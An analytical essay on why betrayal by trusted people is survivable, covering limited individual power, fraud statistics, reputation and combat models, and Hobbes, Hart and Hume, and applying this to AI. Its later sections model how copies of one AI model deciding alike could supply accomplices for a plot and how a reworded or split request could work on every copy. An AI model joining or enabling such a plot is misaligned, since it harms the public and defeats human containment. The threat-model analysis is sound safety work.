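# Limited individual power as an explanation of why human betrayal is survivable

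## The claim, and what a record of good conduct can show

People often decide how much power to give someone by looking at how that person has behaved. A bank lends more to a customer who repaid earlier loans, and an army promotes officers who have served loyally. This practice, track-record trust, sometimes ends in betrayal, when someone with a clean record deliberately uses power against those who granted it. Societies continue the practice anyway, and one explanation is that a single person without helpers cannot defeat or outwit everyone else for long. This explanation matters for artificial intelligence because companies now give work to AI systems that have behaved well so far, and the same limit may not hold for a system that is more capable than people or runs as many copies at once.

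Suppose a bookkeeper at a firm of forty people pays the invoices and balances the accounts for ten years without stealing anything, and the owner makes her head of finance, with sole authority over payments. She then starts paying herself through invented suppliers. The firm loses money, perhaps a great deal, but the firm next door is unaffected. Sooner or later the bank queries a transfer or a colleague notices a supplier nobody has met, and she loses her job and may go to court. She can't stop the bank from talking to the owner or the police from coming.

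Set out in premises, the argument runs like this:

1. People grant one another power largely on the basis of past conduct.
2. Past conduct cannot rule out later betrayal, least of all when the new position offers more to gain.
3. One person without helpers cannot defeat or outwit the rest of society for long.
4. So when a trusted person turns traitor, others can usually contain the betrayal, meaning that they stop it and recover before the harm becomes general or permanent.
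5. A practice that brings large benefits is worth keeping if people can contain its failures.
6. Therefore the limit on individual power, and not good character, explains why people can trust one another on their records.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. The premises explain why people can risk trusting someone based on a track record, but not why most bookkeepers don't steal. If every promoted bookkeeper stole, owners would soon stop promoting people based on past conduct, even if each theft were small.

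### How often, and how badly

Trust depends on how often betrayal happens and on how much damage it does when it happens. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, put both into one rule by treating trust as a bet. Let P be the probability that the other person proves trustworthy, G the gain if so, and L the loss if not. A person with no taste or distaste for risk should place trust when

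P / (1 − P) > L / G.

One of Coleman's cases is a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who committed £200,000 within minutes on the basis of a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner, with nothing signed. The manager knew L, the possible loss, exactly and had a rough idea of G, the shipowner's future business. P, the probability that the shipowner would repay, was hard to judge, and the manager called it the one unknown in the equation.

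The limit on individual power reduces the loss from a betrayal (L). A shipowner who defaults on £200,000 costs the bank £200,000, and cannot use the money to abolish the bank. Good character lowers the probability of betrayal (P). A firm's checks lower both, since the prospect of an audit discourages theft and a rule requiring two signatures caps what one thief can take.

A clean record is some evidence about P but very little about L, as figures on workplace fraud illustrate. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of investigators about 2,402 cases they had closed. Of the perpetrators, 88% had no known earlier fraud charge or conviction, and 85% had no known workplace discipline for fraud. The median loss was $50,000 where the perpetrator had worked there for less than a year, $100,000 after one to five years, $138,000 after six to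 ten, and $200,000 after more than ten. Rank probably accounts for part of that rise, because long service tends to bring authority. Ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000, managers $125,000, and owners and executives $475,000. These figures concern the severity of fraud and don't show that long-serving staff steal more often, because the survey covers only detected frauds and asked each investigator for the largest recent case.

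### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are three competing explanations for why trusting people on their track records works. The first is limited individual power, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called approximate equality. The second is trustworthiness, a disposition not to betray even when betrayal would benefit the person and go unpunished. The third is external controls that make betrayal unattractive or difficult, namely detection, punishment, rewards and divided authority.

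In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier lists morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies as four supports of trust. Morals are part of trustworthiness, and the other three are external controls. He also observes that we can often trust a stranger not to steal without knowing whether the stranger wants to. His list omits the limit on individual power, perhaps because nobody had to build it.

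External controls can produce a good record without any help from character. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) models a population whose members all have the same morals and self-control. They face temptations of varying strength, and each recorded betrayal adds a black mark. After a certain number of marks, nobody trusts that person again. A person betrays only when the temptation exceeds a threshold, which equals the future earnings they would lose from one more black mark, scaled down by the chance that the record is wrong and by the chance of not surviving to the next round. People with more black marks betray less because they are closer to expulsion, which is the opposite of what one would expect if records sorted good people from bad. As the chance that a betrayal goes unrecorded approaches certainty, the threshold falls to zero,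 so any temptation leads to betrayal.

The explanations come apart when circumstances change.

| If trust works because of… | Power grows, detection stays | Detection disappears, power stays ordinary | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the limit on individual power | Betrayal need not become more common, but each case does more harm, and containment fails once one person can hold out against everyone else | Betrayals run on for longer, up to what one person can reach | A single betrayal can do general or permanent harm |
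| trustworthiness | Conduct stays the same | Conduct stays the same | Conduct stays the same |
| external controls | Conduct holds as long as penalties and checks keep pace with the possible gain | Betrayal becomes common, at ordinary size | Betrayal becomes common and large |

Everyday life seldom tests these predictions. The typical bookkeeper is fairly decent, is subject to audit and has little power, so her good conduct fits every row. The informative cases are people who held unusual power or who could have betrayed others without anyone finding out.

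Trustworthiness and limited power can both help explain why human betrayal is survivable. Suppose that 999 people in 1,000 would never betray, whatever the reward. Trustworthiness would then account for nearly all the honest behaviour observed. But if 10,000 people from this population could do permanent harm unseen, about ten would be willing to do it. This is the strongest argument for the claim. High average trustworthiness keeps betrayal rare, but where even one betrayal is too many, something else has to limit the harm.

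### What a thousand clean decisions prove

A clean record can put an upper limit on the estimated probability of betrayal. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is larger than 30. The statistician Hanley published this formula, the "rule of three", in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for operations that have gone well every time so far.

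If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

A bookkeeper who has made 1,000 payment decisions without a theft has shown, at 95% confidence, that her rate of betrayal is at most about 0.3% per decision. If she could lose the firm no more than $100,000 with any one decision, the expected loss is at most 0.003 × $100,000, or $300 per decision. For someone with the same record in a post where one decision could destroy $1 billion, that upper limit is $3 million per decision.

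Suppose delegating a decision is worth $1,000 to the employer. Coleman's rule then requires odds of honesty better than 100 to 1 in the small job. A failure rate of 0.3% gives odds of about 332 to 1, so the record is good enough. The large job requires odds of a million to one. Establishing those odds by the rule of three would take about three million clean decisions, or three thousand years at a thousand decisions a year.

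These figures are upper bounds, and treating them as best guesses can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes a Bayesian approach, which combines the record with what people knew beforehand, and argues that using the 95% bound in later decisions for the sake of caution can backfire. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and using all the available information. The criticism is fair. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely should, after 1,000 clean trials, expect a rate of 1 in 1,002, which lowers the two expected losses to about $100 and $1 million. An employer who knows that bookkeepers rarely steal should expect an even lower rate. But any estimate of the rate multiplies both losses equally, so the second job remains ten thousand times as dangerous per decision.

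### Why a record made at low stakes may not carry over

This arithmetic assumes that future decisions resemble past ones, but a promotion changes the decisions a person faces. A record also rarely shows how hard it was to keep clean. Aperjis and colleagues point out that a repaid loan counts the same on a credit score whether its terms were easy or harsh, and that a typical job reference reports twelve years without a blemish and little else. The bookkeeper's clean record doesn't show whether she turned down a thousand chances to steal or never had one worth taking.

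A dishonest person may also behave well on purpose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how reliable behaviour builds a reputation and when a person gains by exploiting it. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) applies this to an employer who can choose how fast to raise the stakes. In each period of the model, the employer sets a level of trust, α, between 0 and 1, and the employee cooperates or betrays. Cooperation gives both of them an amount proportional to α. Betrayal ends the relationship; the employee gains αx and the employer loses αc. Only the employee knows x, the temptation to betray. A "bad type" is someone whose x is so high that they gain more from betrayal than from a lifetime of honest work at the same level of trust.

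Such a person will still wait if waiting brings a large enough gain. Suppose the employee values a gain one year away at 90% of the same gain today. Leaving wages aside, the employee does better by staying honest for another year whenever the possible gain will grow by more than about 11%, and wages are a further reason to wait. Moving from paying invoices to controlling every account increases the possible gain by far more than that. So a dishonest bookkeeper who expected the promotion would have the same ten clean years as an honest one.

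Hua and Watson find that the employer starts at a low level and raises it gradually, so that bad types reveal themselves while little is at risk. Some evidence suggests that people do build trust this way. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson ran a two-round laboratory game in which players could divide the stakes between the rounds. They reasoned that cooperation benefits when the second round's stakes are larger "but not too much larger" than the first's. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) note that microcredit lenders similarly raise loan sizes step by step for borrowers in good standing.

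Gradual promotion relies on letting some betrayals happen, so it works only if the employer can absorb the losses. In the model, every bad type eventually betrays, but the loss never exceeds c, even at full trust. If betrayal at the top step would cause a loss nobody could absorb, the employer cannot use that step to find out who is trustworthy, and no sequence of smaller steps can fully replace that test.

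### Learning from betrayals that people survive

Bounded harm also lets people learn how common betrayal is. An owner considering whether to promote a bookkeeper has more to go on than the bookkeeper's own thousand decisions, because bookkeepers at other firms have stolen, and those firms, their auditors and the courts survived to count the cases. These counts provide base rates, which measure how often people in a given position betray it and can supply the prior information that a short personal record lacks.

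Survivors also change their arrangements. ACFE has collected more than 24,000 fraud cases since 1996, and in its latest survey 80% of the victim organisations modified their anti-fraud controls after the fraud. Containment protects the rest of society better than it protects the victims, since 56% of them recovered none of their money and only 15% recovered all of it.

Others don't always learn of a betrayal, because victims often keep quiet. Organisations referred 69% of cases to law enforcement in the 2008 edition of the survey, but only 54% in the 2026 edition. Of the organisations that made no referral, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Some perpetrators with clean histories may therefore have had earlier employers who dismissed them and said nothing.

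Historians cannot use a count of past betrayals to estimate the risk of one that nobody could survive. Their count would be zero whether their ancestors had been safe or merely lucky, because a single case would have ended their society. They would have to estimate the danger from smaller betrayals, committed by people with less power and perhaps for different reasons.

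## Philosophers on why no one person can dominate the rest

Greek writers were already arguing in about 400 BCE over the third premise, that one person without helpers cannot defeat or outwit everyone else for long. The fullest early statement comes from an unknown author. Scholars call him the Anonymus Iamblichi, or "Iamblichus's unnamed author", because Iamblichus, a philosopher of the third and fourth centuries CE, copied long passages from him into a book without naming him. Horky, in *Anonymus Iamblichi, On Excellence (Peri Aretēs)*, dates the work to the end of the fifth century BCE, though one pair of editors prefers the middle of the fourth.

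### One man against everyone

The Anonymus was answering people who admired the power to take more than one's share and thought obedience to law was cowardice. He argues that necessity brought people together because they can't survive alone, and that they can't live together without law. Fragment 6, as translated by Wolfsdorf in *The Anonymus Iamblichi*, describes a man "unharmable in his flesh", free from sickness and suffering, and adamantine in body and soul. The Anonymus argues that even this man couldn't ignore the law and go unpunished. Out of respect for law, everyone would become his enemy, and the multitude would overcome him "either through skill or through force". He could keep his position only by using his strength to support the law.

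Many commentators find this unconvincing. *On the Political Outlook of the 'Anonymus Iamblichi'* (Sørensen 2021) repeats their complaint that the thought experiment makes the man invincible, so he cannot lose. This goes slightly too far, because Fragment 6 makes the man impossible to wound, which does not make him able to subdue a city. A crowd that couldn't hurt him might still wall him in, and he couldn't stand over thousands of people at once to make them plough and fight for him. But this defence concedes a lot, since a man whom nobody can kill could go on robbing and murdering for as long as he stayed free. Containing a betrayal requires stopping someone from doing harm as well as from ruling, and stopping the harm is harder.

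Fragment 7 concerns real tyrants, who are not invulnerable. The Anonymus argues that one ordinary man could not take law and justice away from a people who held on to them. He concludes that wherever a tyrant rules, the people had already abandoned the law, and he calls anyone who thinks otherwise stupid. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion goes too far because it leaves out the tyrant's followers. Rulers depend on the obedience of many others, and a few hundred armed supporters may defeat a law-abiding majority that cannot organise in time. The claim is also hard to refute, because anyone who believes it can treat each new tyranny as proof that respect for law had already lapsed.

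In both fragments, the outcome depends on how everyone else behaves. The multitude wins because its members care enough about law to act together. Sørensen quotes the Athenian orator Demosthenes, who similarly told a jury that laws are only inscribed letters, which cannot come running when a victim cries out, and that they have power only if citizens support them. If this is right, limited individual power and good character are not simply rival explanations, because one person is weak against people who will take some trouble to stop him but much stronger against people who look away or accept a bribe.

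The premise also covers outwitting people, not just overpowering them. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, whom Horky treats as the most famous defender of taking more than one's share, says that the weak majority invented law to frighten stronger men out of doing so. Socrates replies that many people together are stronger than one, so by Callicles's own standard their laws are the laws of the stronger. Callicles then says that he meant the more intelligent. This makes it harder to argue that the many can overcome one person, because strength adds up more readily than intelligence does. Ten people can lift a beam that one cannot, but ten weak chess players consulting together may still lose to one strong player.

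### Why a long record ends suspicion

The Anonymus also considered how people come to trust a person's record. Fragment 2 advises anyone who wants a reputation to start young and be consistent. At first other people envy him and wonder whether he is setting a trap, doing admirable things only for show. After enough time they stop envying and doubting him. The Anonymus gives a reason to think they are right. Unlike the art of speaking, which a student can learn from a teacher in a short time, goodness consists of many actions, so nobody can begin it late or complete it quickly. He adds that people are reluctant to accept anyone who suddenly becomes rich, wise or good.

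This argument works reasonably well against an impatient fraud, but poorly against a bookkeeper who stays honest for ten years only because she expects a promotion. Besides, much of fragment 2 describes a change in the observers. Their resistance wears down over time, and they stop thinking that the man is deceiving them. That might happen even if he is.

Fragment 7 gives trust a different basis, calling it "the first thing that comes into being as a result of lawfulness" in Wolfsdorf's translation. Where people respect the law, they share money, and even a little is enough because it circulates. Where they don't, they hoard it and spend their time plotting and guarding against plots. A lender in a lawful city can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the borrower. The Anonymus never joins these fragments into one argument, but together they come close to the claim that limited individual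 power makes trust possible. A long record ends suspicion, and trusting someone is less dangerous when other people are ready to act against an offender.

### From equal weakness to mutual restraint

The best-known argument that no one person can dominate the rest is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 13, he writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength, except in science, which very few people have and only in a few matters. He reasoned that prudence is only experience, which people gain equally by spending equal time on the same things. He also argued that wisdom must be equally distributed because almost everyone is content with their own share, though this contentment is better evidence of vanity.

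Hobbes thought this equality leads to conflict rather than safety. It gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to attack first. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they end up in a war of every man against every man. The weak can form alliances against the strong, but robbers can form them too, and may "come prepared with forces united" to take a farmer's crops, liberty and life. The fact that nobody can win alone gives people a reason to set up a government, and limited trust becomes reasonable only after they do. Hobbes reminds his readers that they lock their chests at home even though laws and public officers exist, and asks what opinion this implies of their children and servants.

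Two chapters later, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes argues that people must keep the agreements they make. He answers an imagined "Fool" who says that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes replies that no one can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without allies, and that a person who openly breaks agreements when it suits him can find allies only if they misjudge him. Because nobody is strong enough to do without other people, everyone needs a reputation that others will accept. The argument is weaker when a betrayal stays secret, and it fails when a single betrayal gains someone so much that he will never need allies again.

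H. L. A. Hart drew a more peaceful conclusion from much the same fact. *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), lists five obvious truths about human life that explain why any society needs certain rules to survive: people are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, and their altruism, their resources, and their understanding and strength of will are limited. Hart's "approximate equality" means that no one is powerful enough to dominate or subdue others for long without cooperation. He grants that people differ in strength, and even more in intellectual capacity, but points out that even the strongest must sleep.

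Hart argues that because nobody can win outright, each person is better off in a system where everyone holds back from violence, however irksome its rules, than under unrestrained aggression. Some people will still enjoy the system's protection while breaking its rules. If they could do so freely, obeying would be foolish, so the system needs organised punishment. Punishment works only if the people who cooperate willingly are stronger than the offenders. Approximate equality makes this likely, since no offender could match a thousand other people in a fight.

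Hart's definition has two qualifications that matter for betrayal. He says that no one can dominate others *for more than a short period*, but a person can do a great deal of harm in a short period. He also says *without co-operation*, so the definition doesn't rule out domination by a leader with willing helpers or by a ruling group. Equality between individuals therefore doesn't protect them against an organised group. Hart points out that such a group can use the force of law to hold other people in permanent inferiority, as slave-owning societies did, and that the subject group may be large or small compared with its masters.

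### What would happen without approximate equality

Hart stresses that approximate equality is contingent. "Things might have been otherwise", he writes, and he imagines a world in which some men are immensely stronger than others and better able to do without rest, either because a few are far above the present average or because most are far below it. The strong would have "much to gain by aggression" and little to gain from compromise. Attempts to punish the strong would fail, and would be at least as dangerous as the offences. The weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get and live under the protection of the strong. Because resources are scarce, Hart expects several rival strong men to emerge, each with his own dependants. They might sometimes fight, though the risk of defeat could keep an uneasy peace.

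In that world the strong men at least restrain one another. Hobbes had considered a man no one could restrain. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he writes that if there had been a man of "power irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. On Hobbes's account, people gave up their natural right to rule only because none of them could enforce it. He uses the point to explain God's authority over human beings, but it also shows how much his political theory depends on no person having such power.

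Hart thought there was no need to imagine giants, because relations between states already show what great inequality does. For centuries, he says, the differences in strength between states made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He left open whether atomic weapons, once available to all, would redress the balance. The comparison is useful, but a state differs from a very strong person because its government needs the cooperation of its own soldiers and taxpayers. It therefore depends on accomplices in a way that Hart's sleepless giant might not. Inequality between states also makes submission more likely but not certain, since weak states can form alliances and many have survived for centuries beside stronger neighbours.

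In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will. He held that the rules of justice get all their authority from their usefulness to society, which he thought "supposes a degree of equality". *Hume on Resentment* also interprets him as restricting true society to people who are roughly equal.

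This passage makes one claim about what the strong owe the weak and another about what would restrain the strong, and a reader can reject the first and still worry about the second. Hume writes that "our compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on our will, but his own examples suggest that this check is unreliable. He says Europeans were so superior to the peoples they colonised that they were tempted to imagine themselves in this position, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also says that men in every country are strong enough, when united, to keep women in subjection, but that women commonly "break the confederacy" by winning men over. Because the colonists acted in organised groups with governments behind them, their example is evidence of how unequal power affects people's conduct, but it does not show that a lone individual ever had such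 power.

### The ring of Gyges

Hart and Hume imagine changes in how strong people are, while Plato, in book 2 of the *Republic*, imagines a change in whether anyone can catch them. In the story of the ring of Gyges, told by Glaucon, one of the speakers, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia finds a gold ring on a corpse. Turning the ring's setting towards his palm makes him invisible but no stronger. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

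The story fits Hobbes's point that a weak man can kill a strong one by a secret plot. Rough equality makes it hard for anyone to dominate the rest, but it also leaves everyone, including kings, exposed to anyone who can approach unseen. The ring greatly weakens external controls on the shepherd, but it reduces his need for accomplices much less. The queen helps him with the murder, and he takes over an office that the Lydians already obeyed. Invisibility would have been much less useful if he had needed to build a kingdom from nothing, since an invisible man can't easily give orders to an army.

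In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon makes the strongest case he can against justice so that Socrates will answer it. He says that people agreed to laws because most of them could not do wrong without also suffering it, and that anyone who could do wrong and escape the consequences would be mad to agree to them. He predicts that a just man and an unjust man would behave in the same way if each had a ring that made him invisible. On this view, people are restrained by weakness and fear of discovery, and trustworthiness contributes nothing. Socrates spends much of the remaining dialogue arguing that justice is good for the person who has it, and concludes in book 10 that people should act justly whether or not they have the ring. This conclusion about how people *should* act does not settle Glaucon's prediction about how they *would* act. Experiments on unpunished dishonesty test that prediction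 better than a story does.

### Reasons for restraint and motives for it

Hart lists limited altruism separately from approximate equality, so character has its own role in his argument. He says people are neither angels nor devils. Rules against harming others would be unnecessary among angels, who are never tempted to do so, and impossible among devils, who would destroy others "reckless of the cost to themselves". Punishment would not deter such a devil, even if he were no stronger than anyone else, because he doesn't care what happens to him. Approximate equality therefore leads to mutual restraint only among people who want to survive, and Hart's argument also depends on enough of them supporting the rules willingly.

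Hart thought that these people obeyed for different reasons. Some calculate that the sacrifices are worth the gains, some care about other people's welfare, and some respect the rules for their own sake. Punishment, he writes, is necessary "not as the normal motive for obedience, but as a guarantee" that those who obey willingly will not lose out to those who don't. He also expected many people to give in to temptation if nobody organised detection and punishment. His position lies between Glaucon's prediction and the belief that decent people need no watching.

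Approximate equality gives people a self-interested reason for restraint, but they may restrain themselves for other reasons. A man who loves his wife may also be better off financially for staying married, but that is not why he stays. Parents of small babies lack much of the self-interested reason, because a baby cannot resist, retaliate or report what happens to it. Babies are in this respect close to the weak creatures Hume imagines, yet most parents look after them. Hume says that families come nearest to the general benevolence that would make justice unnecessary. Some people can therefore hold nearly complete power over others without abusing it. But affection for one's own children does not extend to everyone. The colonists Hume describes may have been kind to their families even though they mistreated native people, and Hart calls human altruism "limited in range and intermittent".

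The good character of the person who holds power also cannot explain how others contain a betrayal, because that character has already failed by the time the betrayal happens. The character of everyone else still matters. If the head of finance steals, and the bank clerk wants a share and the police officer takes bribes, the head of finance has help, even though she is no stronger herself.

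## Simple models of numbers, accomplices and incentives

Hart held that no one is strong enough to dominate others for long without cooperation, but he did not say how strong such a person would have to be. A simple model of combat gives a rough answer. Other models estimate how hard it is to recruit helpers, when honesty is in a person's interest, and how much better a crowd judges than one person does. The models leave out most of what happens in a real society, but each makes a few assumptions that a reader can check against a real case.

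### One fighter against many

The British engineer Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, compared battles fought with swords to battles fought with guns. In a line of swordsmen each man fights roughly one opponent, and extra men have to wait behind. Men with rifles can all fire at the same target. Suppose a red force has R fighters who each put r opponents out of action per minute, and a green force has G fighters who each put out g. If everyone can fire at once, the losses are

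dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates, which shows that rR² − gG² stays the same throughout the battle. The winner is therefore the side with the larger effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

Under the square law, one fighter against n opponents must be n² times as effective as each of them to break even. Against ten people he must be 100 times as effective, because he takes ten times as much fire as in a duel and has ten times as many people to put down, and the two disadvantages multiply. If the ten come at him one at a time, the linear law applies. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, so he needs to be only ten times as effective.

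Many cases fall between these two. MacKay shows that splitting a force into N equal parts and fighting each in turn divides its strength by N. A fighter who meets the ten people in two groups of five therefore needs an effectiveness of 50. The crowd's advantage comes from acting together, as the Anonymus Iamblichi assumed his multitude would. A traitor who can deal with people separately, before they have shared what they know, needs far less ability than one who faces them all at once.

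Better weapons help less than one might expect. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen, and calculated that it would take 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 or so you get by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. Each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would otherwise divide among four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long and does the work of only four.

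Lanchester warned that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly when numbers are small, and this applies to a lone fighter. If hits instead come at random, and the lone fighter is E times as effective as each opponent, his chance of hitting one of k remaining opponents before any of them hits him is E/(E + k). Multiplying these chances for k from 10 down to 1 gives him about a 59% chance of beating ten people when E is 100, and an even chance when E is about 76. The exact figure changes, but the ability he needs still grows roughly with the square of the number of opponents.

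Evidence from real battles gives the square law only weak support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an analysis in which the square law explained 99% of the variation in records from Iwo Jima, but the linear law explained 90%, so a good fit doesn't prove much. Neither law in its basic form fitted the tank battle of Kursk. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, call the evidence for the square law in battle outcomes "scant" and say that most battles come closer to the linear law, because the weaker side can usually reduce its disadvantage.

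Terrain can keep a larger force from fighting all at once. In 1866 two thousand Sioux surrounded 81 American cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year, as Johnson and MacKay recount, a thousand Sioux attacked about thirty men sheltering behind wagons. The Sioux came up a narrow ravine, where the warriors in front blocked the fire of those behind, and the defenders held them off with new breech-loading rifles. Experiments with ants gave a similar result. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Ant warfare*, set 20 large meat ants, which always win single duels, against up to 200 small Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died when wooden strips on the floor kept the smaller ants from surrounding them.

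Larger numbers usually help. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviewed 33 studies of contests between groups of animals, and in 25 of them the larger group won more often than chance. But the square law may be least reliable in the case that matters most here, a very capable fighter against a huge crowd. MacKay points out that a few fighters with vastly better weapons may face something like linear-law conditions, at least early on, because they have plenty of targets and the crowd can't take advantage of its numbers. To match a town of 10,000 people, one person would have to be 100 million times as effective as a resident under the square law, and 10,000 times as effective under the linear law. Both are far beyond any human, but the difference between them matters for a machine.

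The model also starts once fighting has begun, when everyone already knows who the enemy is, and the lone fighter has to defeat everyone else. But someone who poisons a reservoir doesn't need to win a battle, and a trusted insider may do most of the damage before anyone else knows there is a fight.

### Needing accomplices

A person who can't beat everyone alone can look for helpers, as rulers have always had to. Suppose a plot needs m people, each of whom will comply with probability c, and a single refusal ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is cᵐ. With 50 people who are each 90% likely to comply, that chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

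Now suppose that the 50 are copies of one AI model, meaning running sessions with the same trained weights, and that they always decide alike. If one copy would help, all 50 would, so the plot gets all the help it needs with probability 90%. On average, 45 of the 50 comply in both cases, but a group of independent people almost always includes a few who refuse, whereas the copies either all comply or all refuse.

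Real groups fall between these extremes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a comparison of stock predictions by three AI models, represents partial correlation by giving all members of a group the same probability, which varies from one occasion to the next, and letting each member decide independently with that probability. The same method works for the plot. If average compliance stays at 90% and the correlation between any two people's decisions is only 0.1, the chance that all 50 comply rises from 0.5% to about 17%. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 63%. This applies to people as much as to machines, because soldiers who share a commander, a grievance and a fear of the firing squad do not decide independently.

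The calculation is also very sensitive to c. If each person is 99% likely to comply, all 50 do so about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% the figure is 95%. Plotters choose helpers who are likely to comply, such as relatives, old comrades and people with something to hide, and a ruler who spends years promoting loyal officers is in effect raising c.

Another weakness is the assumption that one refusal is fatal. If the plotter can approach 60 people and needs any 50 of them, the chance of success rises from 0.5% to about 97%, provided that those who refuse do nothing to stop the plot. Needing accomplices therefore protects society mainly when refusers are hard to replace or when they talk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* models the risk of exposure. If each of N conspirators has a small chance p of exposing the plot in a given period, deliberately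 or by accident, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 50 people and a 1% chance each per year, that is about 39% a year, and about 92% over five years. If the 50 were copies that always behaved alike, the five-year chance would be only 5%.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* uses a model of this kind to estimate that a plot involving a few thousand people would be exposed within decades, and one involving hundreds of thousands in less than five years. Those estimates depend on p, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the plots that stayed secret. Exposure after decades may also come too late, because a coup needs secrecy for only a few weeks and a plotter who wins may not care who talks afterwards.

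Copies that decide alike can also make a plot much harder. In the 10% of cases where their shared disposition is to refuse, every copy refuses, and the plotter gains nothing by asking more copies. Fifty independent people would all refuse with probability 0.1⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. The difference is larger when refusal is the normal response. If only one person in a hundred would join a plot, someone who could quietly approach 5,000 people would still expect to find 50 recruits. If there is instead a 1% chance that an AI model's shared disposition is to comply, the plot fails 99% of the time, whether the plotter asks 50 copies or 5 million.

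This protection holds only for the same request in the same circumstances. A plotter can reword the request or split it into pieces that each look harmless, and copies that don't remember earlier attempts can't warn one another. A wording that works on one copy works on all of them. People who turn down a conspirator remember it and may become suspicious of the next stranger who asks.

### When honesty pays

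The accomplice calculation takes each person's willingness as given. A model of repeated dealings explains where some of it comes from, at least for people who care only about their own gain. Suppose that an honest person receives a benefit v in every future period for as long as others keep dealing with them. A benefit in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. If others respond to a single betrayal by never dealing with that person again, the betrayer gives up

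δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

A person does better by staying honest as long as the immediate gain from betrayal is smaller than the discounted value of future honest dealing, δv/(1 − δ), where v is the value of one period of honest dealing and δ is the discount factor. With v = 1 and δ = 0.95, this threshold is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so a person will pass up any betrayal worth less than 19 periods of honest dealing.

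If a bookkeeper's job is worth $20,000 a year more to her than the next best one, then at δ = 0.95 she does better by staying honest unless she can steal more than $380,000. If the owner promotes her to a post where she could steal $2 million, the new job would have to be worth about $105,000 a year more than the alternative for self-interest alone to keep her honest. This is one reason for employers to pay people in positions of trust more than they could earn elsewhere.

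If the gain is very large, no realistic salary is enough to keep a person honest. Rearranging the condition shows that a person facing a gain g stays honest only if δ is at least g/(g + v). For a gain worth 1,000 periods of honest dealing, δ must be above 0.999. Hardly anyone gives next year that much weight, if only because people may die or lose their jobs before it comes. The condition also fails near the end of a relationship. A bookkeeper who retires tomorrow has no future dealings to lose, so δ is zero and any gain is enough to make her dishonest, unless she fears prison or cares about her reputation.

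As in the black-mark model, the threshold falls when others may miss a betrayal or fail to punish it. If they discover only half of betrayals, it drops from 19 to 9.5. If they can also punish only one in ten of the betrayers they discover, it drops to 0.95, which is less than one period's benefit. If the betrayal puts the person beyond punishment, the threshold is zero, and Hobbes's answer to the Fool also fails in this case. For example, a general who seizes the government keeps his salary and can add to it.

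Ordinary people can rarely put themselves beyond punishment, because they can't fight off everyone who would punish them. The repeated-dealings model therefore depends on the combat model, and the square law also helps explain why punishers are willing to act. Johnson and MacKay calculate each attacker's risk of death when a group outnumbers equally skilled opponents and fights until they are all dead. At three to one, the risk is 1 in 3 under the linear law but only about 1 in 18 under the square law. At ten to one, the square law puts it at about 1 in 200. When people can gang up on an offender, each of them therefore risks little by punishing him. The risk rises again if the offender has a fortress or a bodyguard.

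Even when the condition holds, it shows only that honesty *can* last among selfish people. Game theorists have proved that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour, including one in which everybody cheats because everybody expects to be cheated. The condition also doesn't cover people who wouldn't steal anyway.

### Pooled judgment

People must recognise a betrayal before they can punish it, and a clever traitor will try to fool them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to expect many people to judge better than one. Suppose a group votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer, and each member independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is more than one half, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority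 in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

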